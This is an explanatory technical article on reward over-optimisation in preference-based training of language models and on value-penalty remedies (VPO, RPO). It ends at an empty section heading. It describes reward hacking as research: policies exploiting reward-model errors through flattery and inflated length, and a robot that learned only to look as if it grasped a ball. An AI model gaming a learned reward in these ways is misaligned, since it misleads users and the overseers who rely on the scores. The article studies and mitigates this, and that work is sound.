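# Value penalties against over-optimisation of a learned reward, and how the penalty weight is chosen

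## Learned rewards and how policies exploit their errors

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system toward a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People pick the better of two outputs, over many pairs. Engineers fit a model to those choices so that it can score outputs no person has seen, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error toward a high score) to adjust the system until its outputs score well. For language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard step in turning a text predictor into an assistant. It is also used in robotics and simulated control, where people compare short clips of behaviour.

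The *policy* is the system being trained. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The *reward model* is the function r(x, y) that engineers fit to the comparisons. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the policy before reinforcement learning, usually a language model already trained to imitate good example answers.

A reward model fitted to a finite set of human choices will contain errors, and training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. Past some point, the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. This is *reward over-optimisation*, a form of reward hacking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery of the user and inflated length among its symptoms, since a reward model often cannot distinguish such surface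 traits from quality. A value penalty is one proposed remedy. It changes the fitting step so that, among reward models that explain the human choices about equally well, the one that gives the lowest scores is selected.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Each record in the data holds a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice. To get from choices to scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward and that the difference between two rewards sets the odds of preferring one to the other:

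P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better response about a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice engineers minimise the loss

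L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the rater picked, y_l is the one the rater turned down, and the sum runs over all comparisons. The function r is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give a careful mathematical account of this fit and of the training that follows it.

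The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x therefore leaves the fit unchanged. For example, scores of 102 and 101 fit a choice as well as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons thus determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt, and a score of 5 has no meaning on its own. The shift is usually fixed by convention, for instance by requiring that responses from the reference policy score zero on average.

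### Training a policy on the fitted reward

With the reward model in hand, the policy could simply maximise its expected score. It would then put all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt, which is rarely what anyone wants. As Xiong and colleagues point out, the maximiser of a "safety reward" would tend to refuse every question. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from π_ref:

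J(r, π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ],

with prompts drawn from the training distribution and responses drawn from π. The KL divergence measures how different two distributions are. It is zero when they coincide, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that π_ref would seldom give. The coefficient β sets the price. J(r, π) is the *value* of the policy π under the reward r.

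This objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy, reweighted toward high scores. A response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. At low β, then, a one-point error in the reward model is enough to turn a very rare response into a common one.

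The solution can be checked by rewriting the objective for a single prompt as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The divergence is never negative and is zero only at π = π_r, so π_r is the maximiser. The highest value any policy can reach under r is therefore the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. This maximum, J*(r), is the quantity that a value penalty penalises. Adding c(x) to all the rewards for a prompt leaves π_r unchanged, because Z(x) grows by the same factor as the numerator, but it raises J*(r) by the average of c(x). The shift is harmless in ordinary training, but it matters to a method that uses the level of J*(r), so such a method needs a fixed baseline.

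### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose ten candidate responses are equally good, and each one's score is its true quality plus an independent error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is too high by 1.54 on average, because it belongs to the response with the largest error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where a manager who always picks the project with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

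The overrating grows with the number of candidates, but each tenfold increase adds less than the last. With three candidates it averages 0.85. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of n standard normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 3.24 for a thousand candidates and about 4.87 for a million.

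*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if estimates are unbiased, the highest one is on average at least as high as its candidate's true value, even when the errors aren't normal. Let A be the candidate with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best. A's estimate minus A's true value is at least A's estimate minus B's true value, because B is truly at least as good. That is at least B's estimate minus B's true value, because A has the higher estimate. This last difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so A's estimate minus its true value averages at least zero.

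The effect is weaker when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, that falls to 50% and the average bias disappears. A reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount therefore does no damage, which is the shift ambiguity again.

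When all candidates are equally good, the only harm in picking the one with the luckiest estimate is that it falls short of that estimate. Real losses come when candidates differ in quality and the errors differ in size. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with actions that appear unequally often in the data. The estimate for an action tried N times has a variance of 1/N, so an action tried once can look very good by luck. If one action is truly worth 1 and has been tried 100 times, while fifty others are worth 0 and have been tried once each, the good action's estimate will be close to 1, but the highest of the other fifty estimates will average about 2.25. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will almost always choose a worthless one. The problem is far larger for a language model, because it can produce a practically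 unlimited number of responses and the comparisons cover very few of them.

### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive because every stage of training needs a large batch of new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy, a GPT-3-type model with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, optimised only the proxy score, while the experimenters tracked the gold score.

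They applied the optimisation pressure in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way the proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold gain then followed

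R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants. In the best-of-n case the peak sits at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the formula has the policy back where it started. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where the prediction held up.

Training proxies on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies were also less prone to over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting policy. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score attainable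 at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may be sensitive to training settings, so it should not be treated as a general law.

Those models are now old, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

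The closest recent follow-up is *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and data sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, it tests best-of-n selection up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and records the highest gold gain at any n. That peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by a factor of only 1.4.

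Their explanation ties the experiments back to the selection effect. Treat true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation s. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, nobody can gain more from them than the expected maximum of that many draws. A KL budget of K imposes a separate cap. Together these give

gain ≤ s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data have nothing more to offer, and further optimisation risks fitting the policy to the proxy's mistakes. The law concerns the height of the peak and not the depth of the fall beyond it, and Aouad and colleagues leave human raters and full policy training to future work. As support for the 2022 findings it is strong on how data limit the achievable gain, and weaker on how badly things go afterwards.

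### Thin data and wrong models

Independent noise in the proxy cannot explain why gold scores fall. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. Each extra point of proxy score then adds Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold score, or half a point if the two variances are equal. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. They attribute most of the observed decline to responses drifting out of the range in which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well beyond the point where readers stop benefiting.

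These errors can have two different causes. Sometimes there is too little data. For example, if nobody compared very long answers, the reward model has to extrapolate to them, and a few thousand such comparisons would fix the error. In other cases the reward model stays wrong however much data it gets, either because its form cannot represent what people care about or because the raters themselves err in a consistent direction. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball. More ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. Their own experiments exclude this problem by design, because the gold model defines the true reward and its labels are therefore never wrong.

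Most theoretical work recommends *pessimism*, which means judging a policy by a low but plausible estimate of its value. This remedy targets errors that come from sparse data and offers no general protection against errors that more data would not fix.

### The decomposition behind pessimism

Write r_true for the true reward, r̂ for the fitted one, and π̂ for the policy that maximises J(r̂, π). Choose any other policy π as a comparator, for example the best policy there is. Let err(π) = J(r̂, π) − J(r_true, π) be the amount by which r̂ overestimates π, and define err(π̂) in the same way. The loss from ending up with π̂ instead of π is then exactly

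loss = err(π̂) − err(π) − [J(r̂, π̂) − J(r̂, π)].

The difference in square brackets cannot be negative, because π̂ has the highest value under r̂. Dropping it leaves

loss ≤ (how far r̂ underestimates π) + (how far r̂ overestimates π̂).

The KL penalties cancel inside err(π) and err(π̂), so both terms consist only of reward errors. A shift in r̂ also cancels, because it changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts.

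The two terms behave differently. The comparator π does not depend on the data, so if the estimates are unbiased, its underestimation averages to zero. The policy π̂ was chosen because its estimate was high, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. Jin and colleagues call the resulting error "spurious correlation", because the choice of policy and the error in its estimate both come from the same data set.

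Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain what this means for data collection. Underestimation stays small if just one good policy gets a fair estimate, whereas overestimation stays small only if no policy is badly overrated. A learner that takes its estimates at face value can guarantee the latter only with data about every policy. They also argue that the worst case is close to the typical one, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most policies are poorly covered by the data, so a policy that ranks highest by luck is probably bad.

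Pessimism exploits the asymmetry. Suppose a margin Γ(x, y) is known to bound the error of r̂ at each response, and train the policy on r̂ − Γ. The lowered reward never exceeds the true one, so the overestimation term drops to zero or below. The price appears in the other term. The comparator's reward was already uncertain by up to Γ, and the learner has now subtracted Γ on top, so the underestimation can reach 2Γ. The result is

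loss ≤ 2 · E[Γ(x, y)], with responses drawn from the comparator π.

The bound no longer involves policies that are missing from the data. It depends instead on *coverage* of the comparator, which is how well the data represent the responses that policy would give. In the example with fifty-one actions, subtracting two standard errors lowers the good action's estimated reward from about 1 to 0.8, and the highest estimate among the worthless actions from about 2.25 to 0.25 on average. The learner then picks the good action roughly seven times in eight. If the good action had been tried only once, the same subtraction would have lowered its estimate from about 1 to −1, and the learner could not have singled it out from the data.

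Buckman and colleagues analyse a learner with a partial penalty, which subtracts a fraction c of the full margin. Its bound contains (1 + c) times the uncertainty about the comparator plus (1 − c) times the uncertainty about the worst-covered policy, so raising c from 0 to 1 doubles the first term and removes the second. The best c generally lies between these extremes and depends on the data, so someone has to choose the strength of a pessimistic penalty.

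For a class of sequential decision problems with linear structure, Jin and colleagues prove that if the data cover the optimal policy well, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of recorded trajectories, regardless of what else the data leave out. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times the data. Xiong and colleagues extend the argument to human comparisons and the KL-regularised objective, assuming a reward that is linear in known features. Because comparisons give information only about differences in reward, their margin measures uncertainty relative to a baseline. When the baseline is the average response of the reference policy π_ref, the bound for one version of their method is zero if π_ref is also the comparator. With high probability, that version therefore produces a policy no worse than π_ref, where training began, even if coverage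 is poor.

These guarantees all require a margin that bounds the error. For linear models, a formula gives this margin. A neural reward model outputs only a score, so some methods estimate the margin from the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. A value penalty instead lowers the estimates during fitting, without computing a margin.

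## How a value penalty works

A value penalty changes which reward model counts as the best fit to the comparisons. Let ℓ(r, D) be the fitting loss of a reward model r on the comparison data D, summed over all comparisons. Ordinary fitting minimises ℓ(r, D) alone. A value penalty adds a term to it, and training then has two steps:

r̂ minimises ℓ(r, D) + α·J*(r), and

π̂ maximises J(r̂, π).

Here J*(r) is the highest value any policy can reach under r after subtracting the KL penalty, and the penalty weight α sets how much fit to give up for a lower J*(r). Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, some researchers use "value penalty" for a divergence penalty subtracted inside the value estimates, and others use it for any term that lowers predicted values.

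Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a, b and c. Raters preferred a to b in eight of ten comparisons, and nobody compared c with either. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and β = 1. The best fit sets a's score log 4 (about 1.39) above b's, because a is then predicted to be preferred to b 80% of the time. For example, a could score 0.69 and b −0.69.

The data contain no information about c, so every score for c fits equally well, with a loss of about 5.0. If the reward model scores c at 3, the best policy under that reward gives c 89% of the time, and J*(r) is 2.02. If it scores c at −3, the best policy gives c only 2% of the time, and J*(r) is −0.16. Ordinary fitting does not favour either reward model, but a value penalty favours the second because its J*(r) is lower.

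A policy exploits the best attainable value, J*(r), so the penalty acts on that rather than on the average score. J*(r) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. The exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight, so one badly overrated response can raise J*(r) a great deal while barely changing the average score.

### The same term with the opposite sign

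*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced this objective for learning from human comparisons. The idea comes from a method that Kumar and Becker published in 1982 for controlling a system whose behaviour is not fully known. The natural approach to that control problem is to fit the system's unknown parameters θ by maximum likelihood, act as if the fitted values were correct, and refit as new observations come in.

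That approach can get stuck on a wrong estimate. As *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recounts, Mandl showed in 1974 that it finds the true parameters under an identifiability condition. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without this condition, the estimate is guaranteed to be correct only for the actions the controller keeps taking. If the estimate wrongly rates an action as poor, the controller stops taking that action and never gets the data to correct the error.

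Kumar and Becker noticed that the resulting errors all lean the same way. Let θ̂ be the estimate on which the controller settles, and φ̂ the policy that is optimal for it. *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019) sets out their argument, which in the present notation is

J*(θ̂) = J(θ̂, φ̂) = J(θ_true, φ̂) ≤ J*(θ_true).

The first equality holds because φ̂ is optimal for θ̂, and the second because the estimate is correct for the actions that φ̂ takes. The inequality holds because no policy has a higher value than the optimal one. The estimated optimal value is therefore never higher than the best value the system can achieve, and may be lower.

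To correct this, Kumar and Becker added α(t)·J*(θ) to the log-likelihood. This term favours parameters under which a high reward is possible, so the controller returns to actions it had neglected. According to *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the weight α(t) must grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of observations t, so that the bonus never disappears but the data eventually outweigh it. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) applies the same principle to rewards modelled by neural networks.

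The value penalty reverses the sign of a term invented to encourage optimism. Which sign is appropriate depends on whether new data arrive. A learner that keeps acting will try the actions it overrates and discover the mistake, so the errors that survive are underestimates. A learner with a fixed data set can't correct its overestimates this way, which leaves it exposed to the optimizer's curse. Cen and colleagues therefore reward high value when raters can judge new responses during training, and penalise it when the data set is fixed.

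### Why the penalty needs a baseline

The penalised objective has no minimum as it stands, because of the shift ambiguity. In the example, subtracting 100 from all three scores lowers J*(r) by 100 without changing the loss or the best policy, and this can be repeated without limit.

Cen and colleagues remove the loophole with a *calibration policy*, π_cal, which is a fixed distribution of responses. They admit only reward functions that satisfy

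E[ r(x, y) ] = 0, with prompts from the training distribution and responses from π_cal.

Any constant would work as well as zero. The condition does not rule out any pattern of preferences, because any reward function can be shifted to meet it without changing the preferences it implies. Under this condition, J*(r) is the most by which a policy's average reward can exceed that of π_cal, after subtracting the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Two natural choices for π_cal are the reference policy and the responses that raters preferred.

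The baseline also determines which scores the penalty pushes down. Raising the score of one response by a small amount raises J*(r) by that amount times π_r(y|x), the probability with which the best policy gives the response. It also raises the average under π_cal, by the same amount times π_cal(y|x), and the baseline subtracts this. The net pressure on the score is therefore proportional to

π_r(y|x) − π_cal(y|x).

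The penalty lowers the scores of responses that the best policy would give more often than π_cal does, and raises the scores of those it would give less often. In the example, if c has a score of 3, the best policy gives c 89% of the time. Unless π_cal gives c at least that often, the penalty lowers c's score, and no comparison counteracts this.

### From a penalised reward to a training loss

Computing J*(r) directly would require finding the best policy again at every step of the reward model's training. VPO avoids this with a technique from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

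DPO takes the formula for π_r, the best policy under a reward, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward, which can be read off from its probabilities. The term β log Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the remaining difference into the fitting loss gives the DPO loss:

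ℓ_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ),

with y_w and y_l again the chosen and the rejected response. Minimising it trains the policy directly, and fits a reward model implicitly.

The value term yields to the same substitution. J*(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts, and the formula for the reward can be rearranged to give

β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ].

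The left side does not involve y, so the right side has the same value for every response. Averaging it over any distribution of responses therefore changes nothing. Cen and colleagues average it over π_cal, under which the rewards come to zero by construction. What remains is

J*(r) = −β · E[ log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ], with responses drawn from π_cal.

The highest attainable value is minus β times the mean log-ratio on calibration responses. If the policy has made those responses less likely than under π_ref, it must have moved probability to responses whose implicit reward is above the baseline, and the formula measures that predicted gain.

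Adding α·J*(r) to the DPO loss, and dropping the part that depends only on π_ref, gives the VPO loss for a fixed data set:

ℓ_DPO(π) − αβ · E[ log π(y|x) ], with responses drawn from π_cal.

A value penalty on the reward thus becomes a term that raises the likelihood of calibration responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time), so this term is the ordinary loss for training a model to imitate example text. Training requires only a sample of responses from π_cal, not a reward model or an estimate of uncertainty.

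The extra term also repairs a known weakness of DPO, whose loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. The policy can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The freed probability goes to responses that nobody compared. If π_cal consists of preferred responses, the value term penalises this.

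Up to a constant, the added term equals αβ times KL(π_cal ‖ π), so it is smallest when the policy equals π_cal. When π_cal is the reference policy, the result resembles the usual KL penalty with the two distributions swapped. This KL averages over π_cal's responses, so the penalty is large when the policy gives very low probability to a response that π_cal often gives.

### The three answers again

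The example can now be solved exactly. Let q be a's share of the probability that the policy gives to a and b together. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, q is also the implicit reward model's predicted chance that a beats b. The DPO loss is then

−8 log q − 2 log(1 − q).

The loss is smallest at q = 0.8 and does not include c, so the policy could give c a probability of 0% or 99% without changing it.

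Now let π_cal give a and b a probability of one half each, and write s for the policy's total probability on a and b. The value term adds

−(α/2)·[ log q + log(1 − q) ] − α log s.

Only the last piece involves s, and it is smallest at s = 1. Training to the minimum therefore drives c's probability to zero, however small α is. The rest of the objective gives

q = (8 + α/2)/(10 + α),

which is 77.3% at α = 1 and 65% at α = 10. The penalty acts on a and b exactly like α imaginary comparisons split evenly between them. Real data can outweigh imaginary comparisons. With 800 wins in 1,000 comparisons and α = 10, a's share would be 79.7%.

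If π_cal is instead the reference policy, the part of the value term that involves s becomes −(α/3)·[ 2 log s + log(1 − s) ], which is smallest at s = 2/3. So for every positive α, the policy gives c one third of its probability, the same as the reference policy does. The share of the remaining two thirds that goes to a is (8 + α/3)/(10 + 2α/3).

| Calibration policy | α | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
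| None (no penalty) | 0 | 80% of a and b together | 20% of a and b together | undetermined |
| a and b equally | 1 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 0% |
| a and b equally | 10 | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Reference policy | 1 | 52.1% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| Reference policy | 10 | 45.3% | 21.3% | 33.3% |
| Winners of the ten comparisons | any positive value | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

The last row sets π_cal to the observed winners: a won eight times and b won twice. The penalty then removes c without changing the ratio of a to b, but only because β is 1. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss alone would favour a over b by about a million to one, and imitating the winners would pull the policy back toward four to one.

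All these results follow from one condition. When the reward model can score each response to a prompt freely, the penalised fit satisfies, for every response y,

α·[ π(y) − π_cal(y) ] = (comparisons y won) − (comparisons the model expected y to win).

The policy can give a response more probability than π_cal does only if the response wins more often than the fitted reward predicts. For a response that nobody compared, the right side of the condition is zero, so the policy and π_cal give it the same probability. The condition is only a guide for a neural reward model, which cannot set each response's score independently because changing one score changes others.

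A value penalty is therefore pessimistic relative to π_cal, and doesn't treat unfamiliar responses as bad in any absolute sense. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer c a third of the time, a penalty calibrated to that policy keeps c at a third, while a penalty calibrated to a and b eliminates c even if it is the best answer. Changing α doesn't help in either case, as long as it stays above zero.

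### Playing against the least favourable reward

The link with pessimism becomes clearer when the objective is written as a game. Since J*(r) is the maximum of J(r, π) over policies, the penalised fit solves

min over r, max over π, of ℓ(r, D) + α·J(r, π).

The expression is convex in r, because the fitting loss is convex in the scores and the value is linear in them. It is strictly concave in π because of the KL penalty. Cen and colleagues use these two properties to show that r̂ and π̂ form a *saddle point*, which means that neither can improve its side of the objective while the other stays fixed. The order of the two operations can then be reversed, and dividing by α gives

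π̂ maximises, over policies π, the minimum over r of J(r, π) + ℓ(r, D)/α.

A value penalty works like an opponent who sees the policy and chooses the reward that makes it look worst, but who is penalised for any loss of fit to the data. Training finds the policy that does best against this opponent. At a low α, the opponent has to stay close to the best-fitting reward. Raising α makes poor fit count less against the opponent, which gives it more freedom to choose.

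In the example, when π_cal covers only a and b, the opponent can lower c's score without raising the others. Any policy that gives c some probability has a worst-case value of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids c. When π_cal is the reference policy, the three scores must sum to zero, so lowering c's score means raising the others. The opponent lowers c's score if the policy chooses c more than a third of the time, and raises it if the policy chooses c less often. The opponent gains nothing from either change only when the policy chooses c exactly a third of the time.

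More conventional pessimistic methods choose a set of plausible rewards in advance, such as those whose loss is within δ of the best fit, and maximise the worst value over that set. VPO's game is equivalent to such a problem with a tolerance δ that depends on the policy and on α. VPO doesn't require constructing the set, which is the hard part with a neural network, but it still requires choosing α.

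The saddle point also shows how the penalty controls overestimation without a margin. Since r̂ is the opponent's best reply to π̂, replacing it with the true reward cannot lower the objective:

ℓ(r̂, D) + α·J(r̂, π̂) ≤ ℓ(r_true, D) + α·J(r_true, π̂).

Rearranging this gives

J(r̂, π̂) − J(r_true, π̂) ≤ [ ℓ(r_true, D) − ℓ(r̂, D) ]/α.

The left side is how much r̂ overestimates the trained policy's value, which is the term in the loss decomposition that is subject to the optimizer's curse. The right side is how much better the fitted reward explains the data than the true reward does, divided by α. A fitted model gains this advantage by fitting noise, and if its number of parameters is fixed, the advantage hardly grows as comparisons are added. The bound requires no data on π̂'s responses.

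The drawback is again that the other term, the underestimation of a good comparator policy, grows with α. For rewards that are linear in known features, Cen and colleagues balance the two terms by letting α grow as the square root of the number of comparisons. The argument also assumes that the model can represent the true reward. A neural network's fitting loss is not convex in its weights, so for a language model the saddle point is an idealisation.

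### A second route to the same loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reached nearly the same method independently. Both papers appeared in May 2024, and Cen and colleagues describe the two as concurrent. Liu and colleagues began with the game and ended with the loss. Their policy maximises

the minimum over r of η · { E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) ] − β · E[ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] } + ℓ̄(r, D),

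where y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a fixed "baseline policy", and ℓ̄ is the loss averaged over comparisons. Subtracting the baseline's reward does the same work as VPO's condition that rewards average to zero under π_cal. Because the loss is an average, their weight η corresponds to α divided by the number of comparisons.

They then prove that the minimum and maximum can be swapped if the class of reward models is compact and satisfies a convexity condition, which linear models meet. Substituting the formula for the best policy turns the game into the DPO loss plus ηβ times an imitation loss on responses from the baseline policy. They call this method regularized preference optimization (RPO) and prove that it performs nearly as well as any comparator the data cover. The proof does not require linear rewards, so in that respect it is more general than the one for VPO.

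Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners were already adding imitation losses to preference training because it seemed to help. Their contribution was to explain the practice as a form of pessimism. They also explain why tuning DPO's coefficient β cannot replace the imitation loss. For each comparison, the DPO gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weight on both. Changing β changes the size of this step but not its direction, whereas the imitation loss adds a step in a different direction.

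Their illustration also has three answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison, in which a beat b. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how the rest is split between a and c, so a policy that gives c, the worst answer, half the time is still a valid solution. RPO with the preferred response as its baseline gives all the probability to a, which is the right result here but depends on one rater's choice. If that rater had made a mistake, the penalty would have reinforced it, because RPO applies no pessimism to the responses it uses as its baseline.

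### VPO on fixed data sets

Cen and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on two artificial problems and one language task. The artificial problems were *bandits*, in which a learner chooses an action and receives a reward, and the choice has no later consequences. One had ten actions, with true rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The other had fifty actions, with rewards linear in ten features that depended on a randomly drawn context. Averaged over 50 runs of each, the penalised learner came closer to the best policy's performance than a learner that used plain maximum likelihood, and both improved with more data.

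These tests are easy. The same reference policy generated the data and served as π_cal. In the ten-action problem, the policy's most common action is by construction at most 2.7 times as likely as its rarest, so a data set of reasonable size will include every action. The results show that the penalty helps when estimates are noisy, but they provide little evidence about responses that are missing from the data.

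For the language task, Cen and colleagues took 1,119 training questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and paired each correct answer with three wrong ones, which gave 3,357 comparisons. They trained Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Flan-T5-XL, for 3,000 steps each, and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps. They compared VPO with DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. They tuned all three methods on validation data and chose α = 1 for VPO.

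DPO's accuracy dropped after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held up. Accuracy here measures true quality rather than a learned score, so DPO's decline is a real case of over-optimisation. The size of the benefit is harder to judge because the paper presents the accuracies only as curves, which span just a few percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama and Flan-T5. The published version claims that VPO performs significantly better than IPO, but claims only that it is more robust than DPO to long training.

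The main difficulty is that π_cal was the distribution of correct answers, so the value penalty amounts to supervised training on the answer key. DPO was trained on the same correct answers, but only as winners of comparisons, and its loss rewards favouring the right answer over the wrong ones even if the right answer remains unlikely. The experiment lacked a natural control, supervised training on the correct answers alone, so it can't separate the benefit of pessimism from the benefit of imitating known correct answers. The comparisons also contained no errors and covered every wrong choice, which is rare in human preference data.

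### RPO on chat models

Liu and colleagues trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters on ordinary chat data. They trained the Mistral-family model on UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma-family model on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They used the preferred responses as the baseline. RPO and DPO had the same settings apart from the added term.

GPT-4 then judged responses to 150 held-out prompts for each model. RPO's win rate against DPO was 56% for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. Further tests mostly pointed the same way:

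| Test | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Mistral model (score from 1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma model | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral model (win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length) | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma model | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| GSM8K school mathematics, Gemma model | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma model | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma model | 50.0% | 49.8% |
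| MBPP programming, Gemma model | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP Plus, Gemma model | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The largest gain is in mathematics, where DPO left the Gemma model at its starting score of 45% and RPO raised it by more than four points. But for the mathematics, science and programming tests, Liu and colleagues used a variant that divides the imitation loss by the length of each response. This normalised loss no longer equals the value J*(r) of the implicit reward, so these results support adding an imitation loss more directly than they support the theory behind it.

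Liu and colleagues support their claim that RPO reduces over-optimisation with the log-probability of the preferred responses, which fell steadily during DPO training and stayed notably higher under RPO. But RPO's added term raises this same quantity, so the result confirms that the term works as intended without showing that responses got better. The judgements and benchmark scores are separate evidence of quality, but they compare finished models and, unlike the ARC-Challenge curves, don't show how quality changes as training continues.

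## Value penalties with a separate reward model and in control tasks

VPO and RPO need the KL penalty because it gives an exact formula for the best policy, and that formula lets a policy be used in place of the reward model. Without the penalty, the best policy's probabilities would show only which response scored highest.

Keeping the reward model separate removes this restriction. The penalty can then apply to the value of any policy that engineers can sample from, and any optimiser can use the finished reward model. But the highest-scoring responses change whenever the reward model does, so training has to keep finding them again. Most such methods alternate between updating the policy to raise its score and updating the reward model to lower that score.

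### PET: penalising the best of n responses

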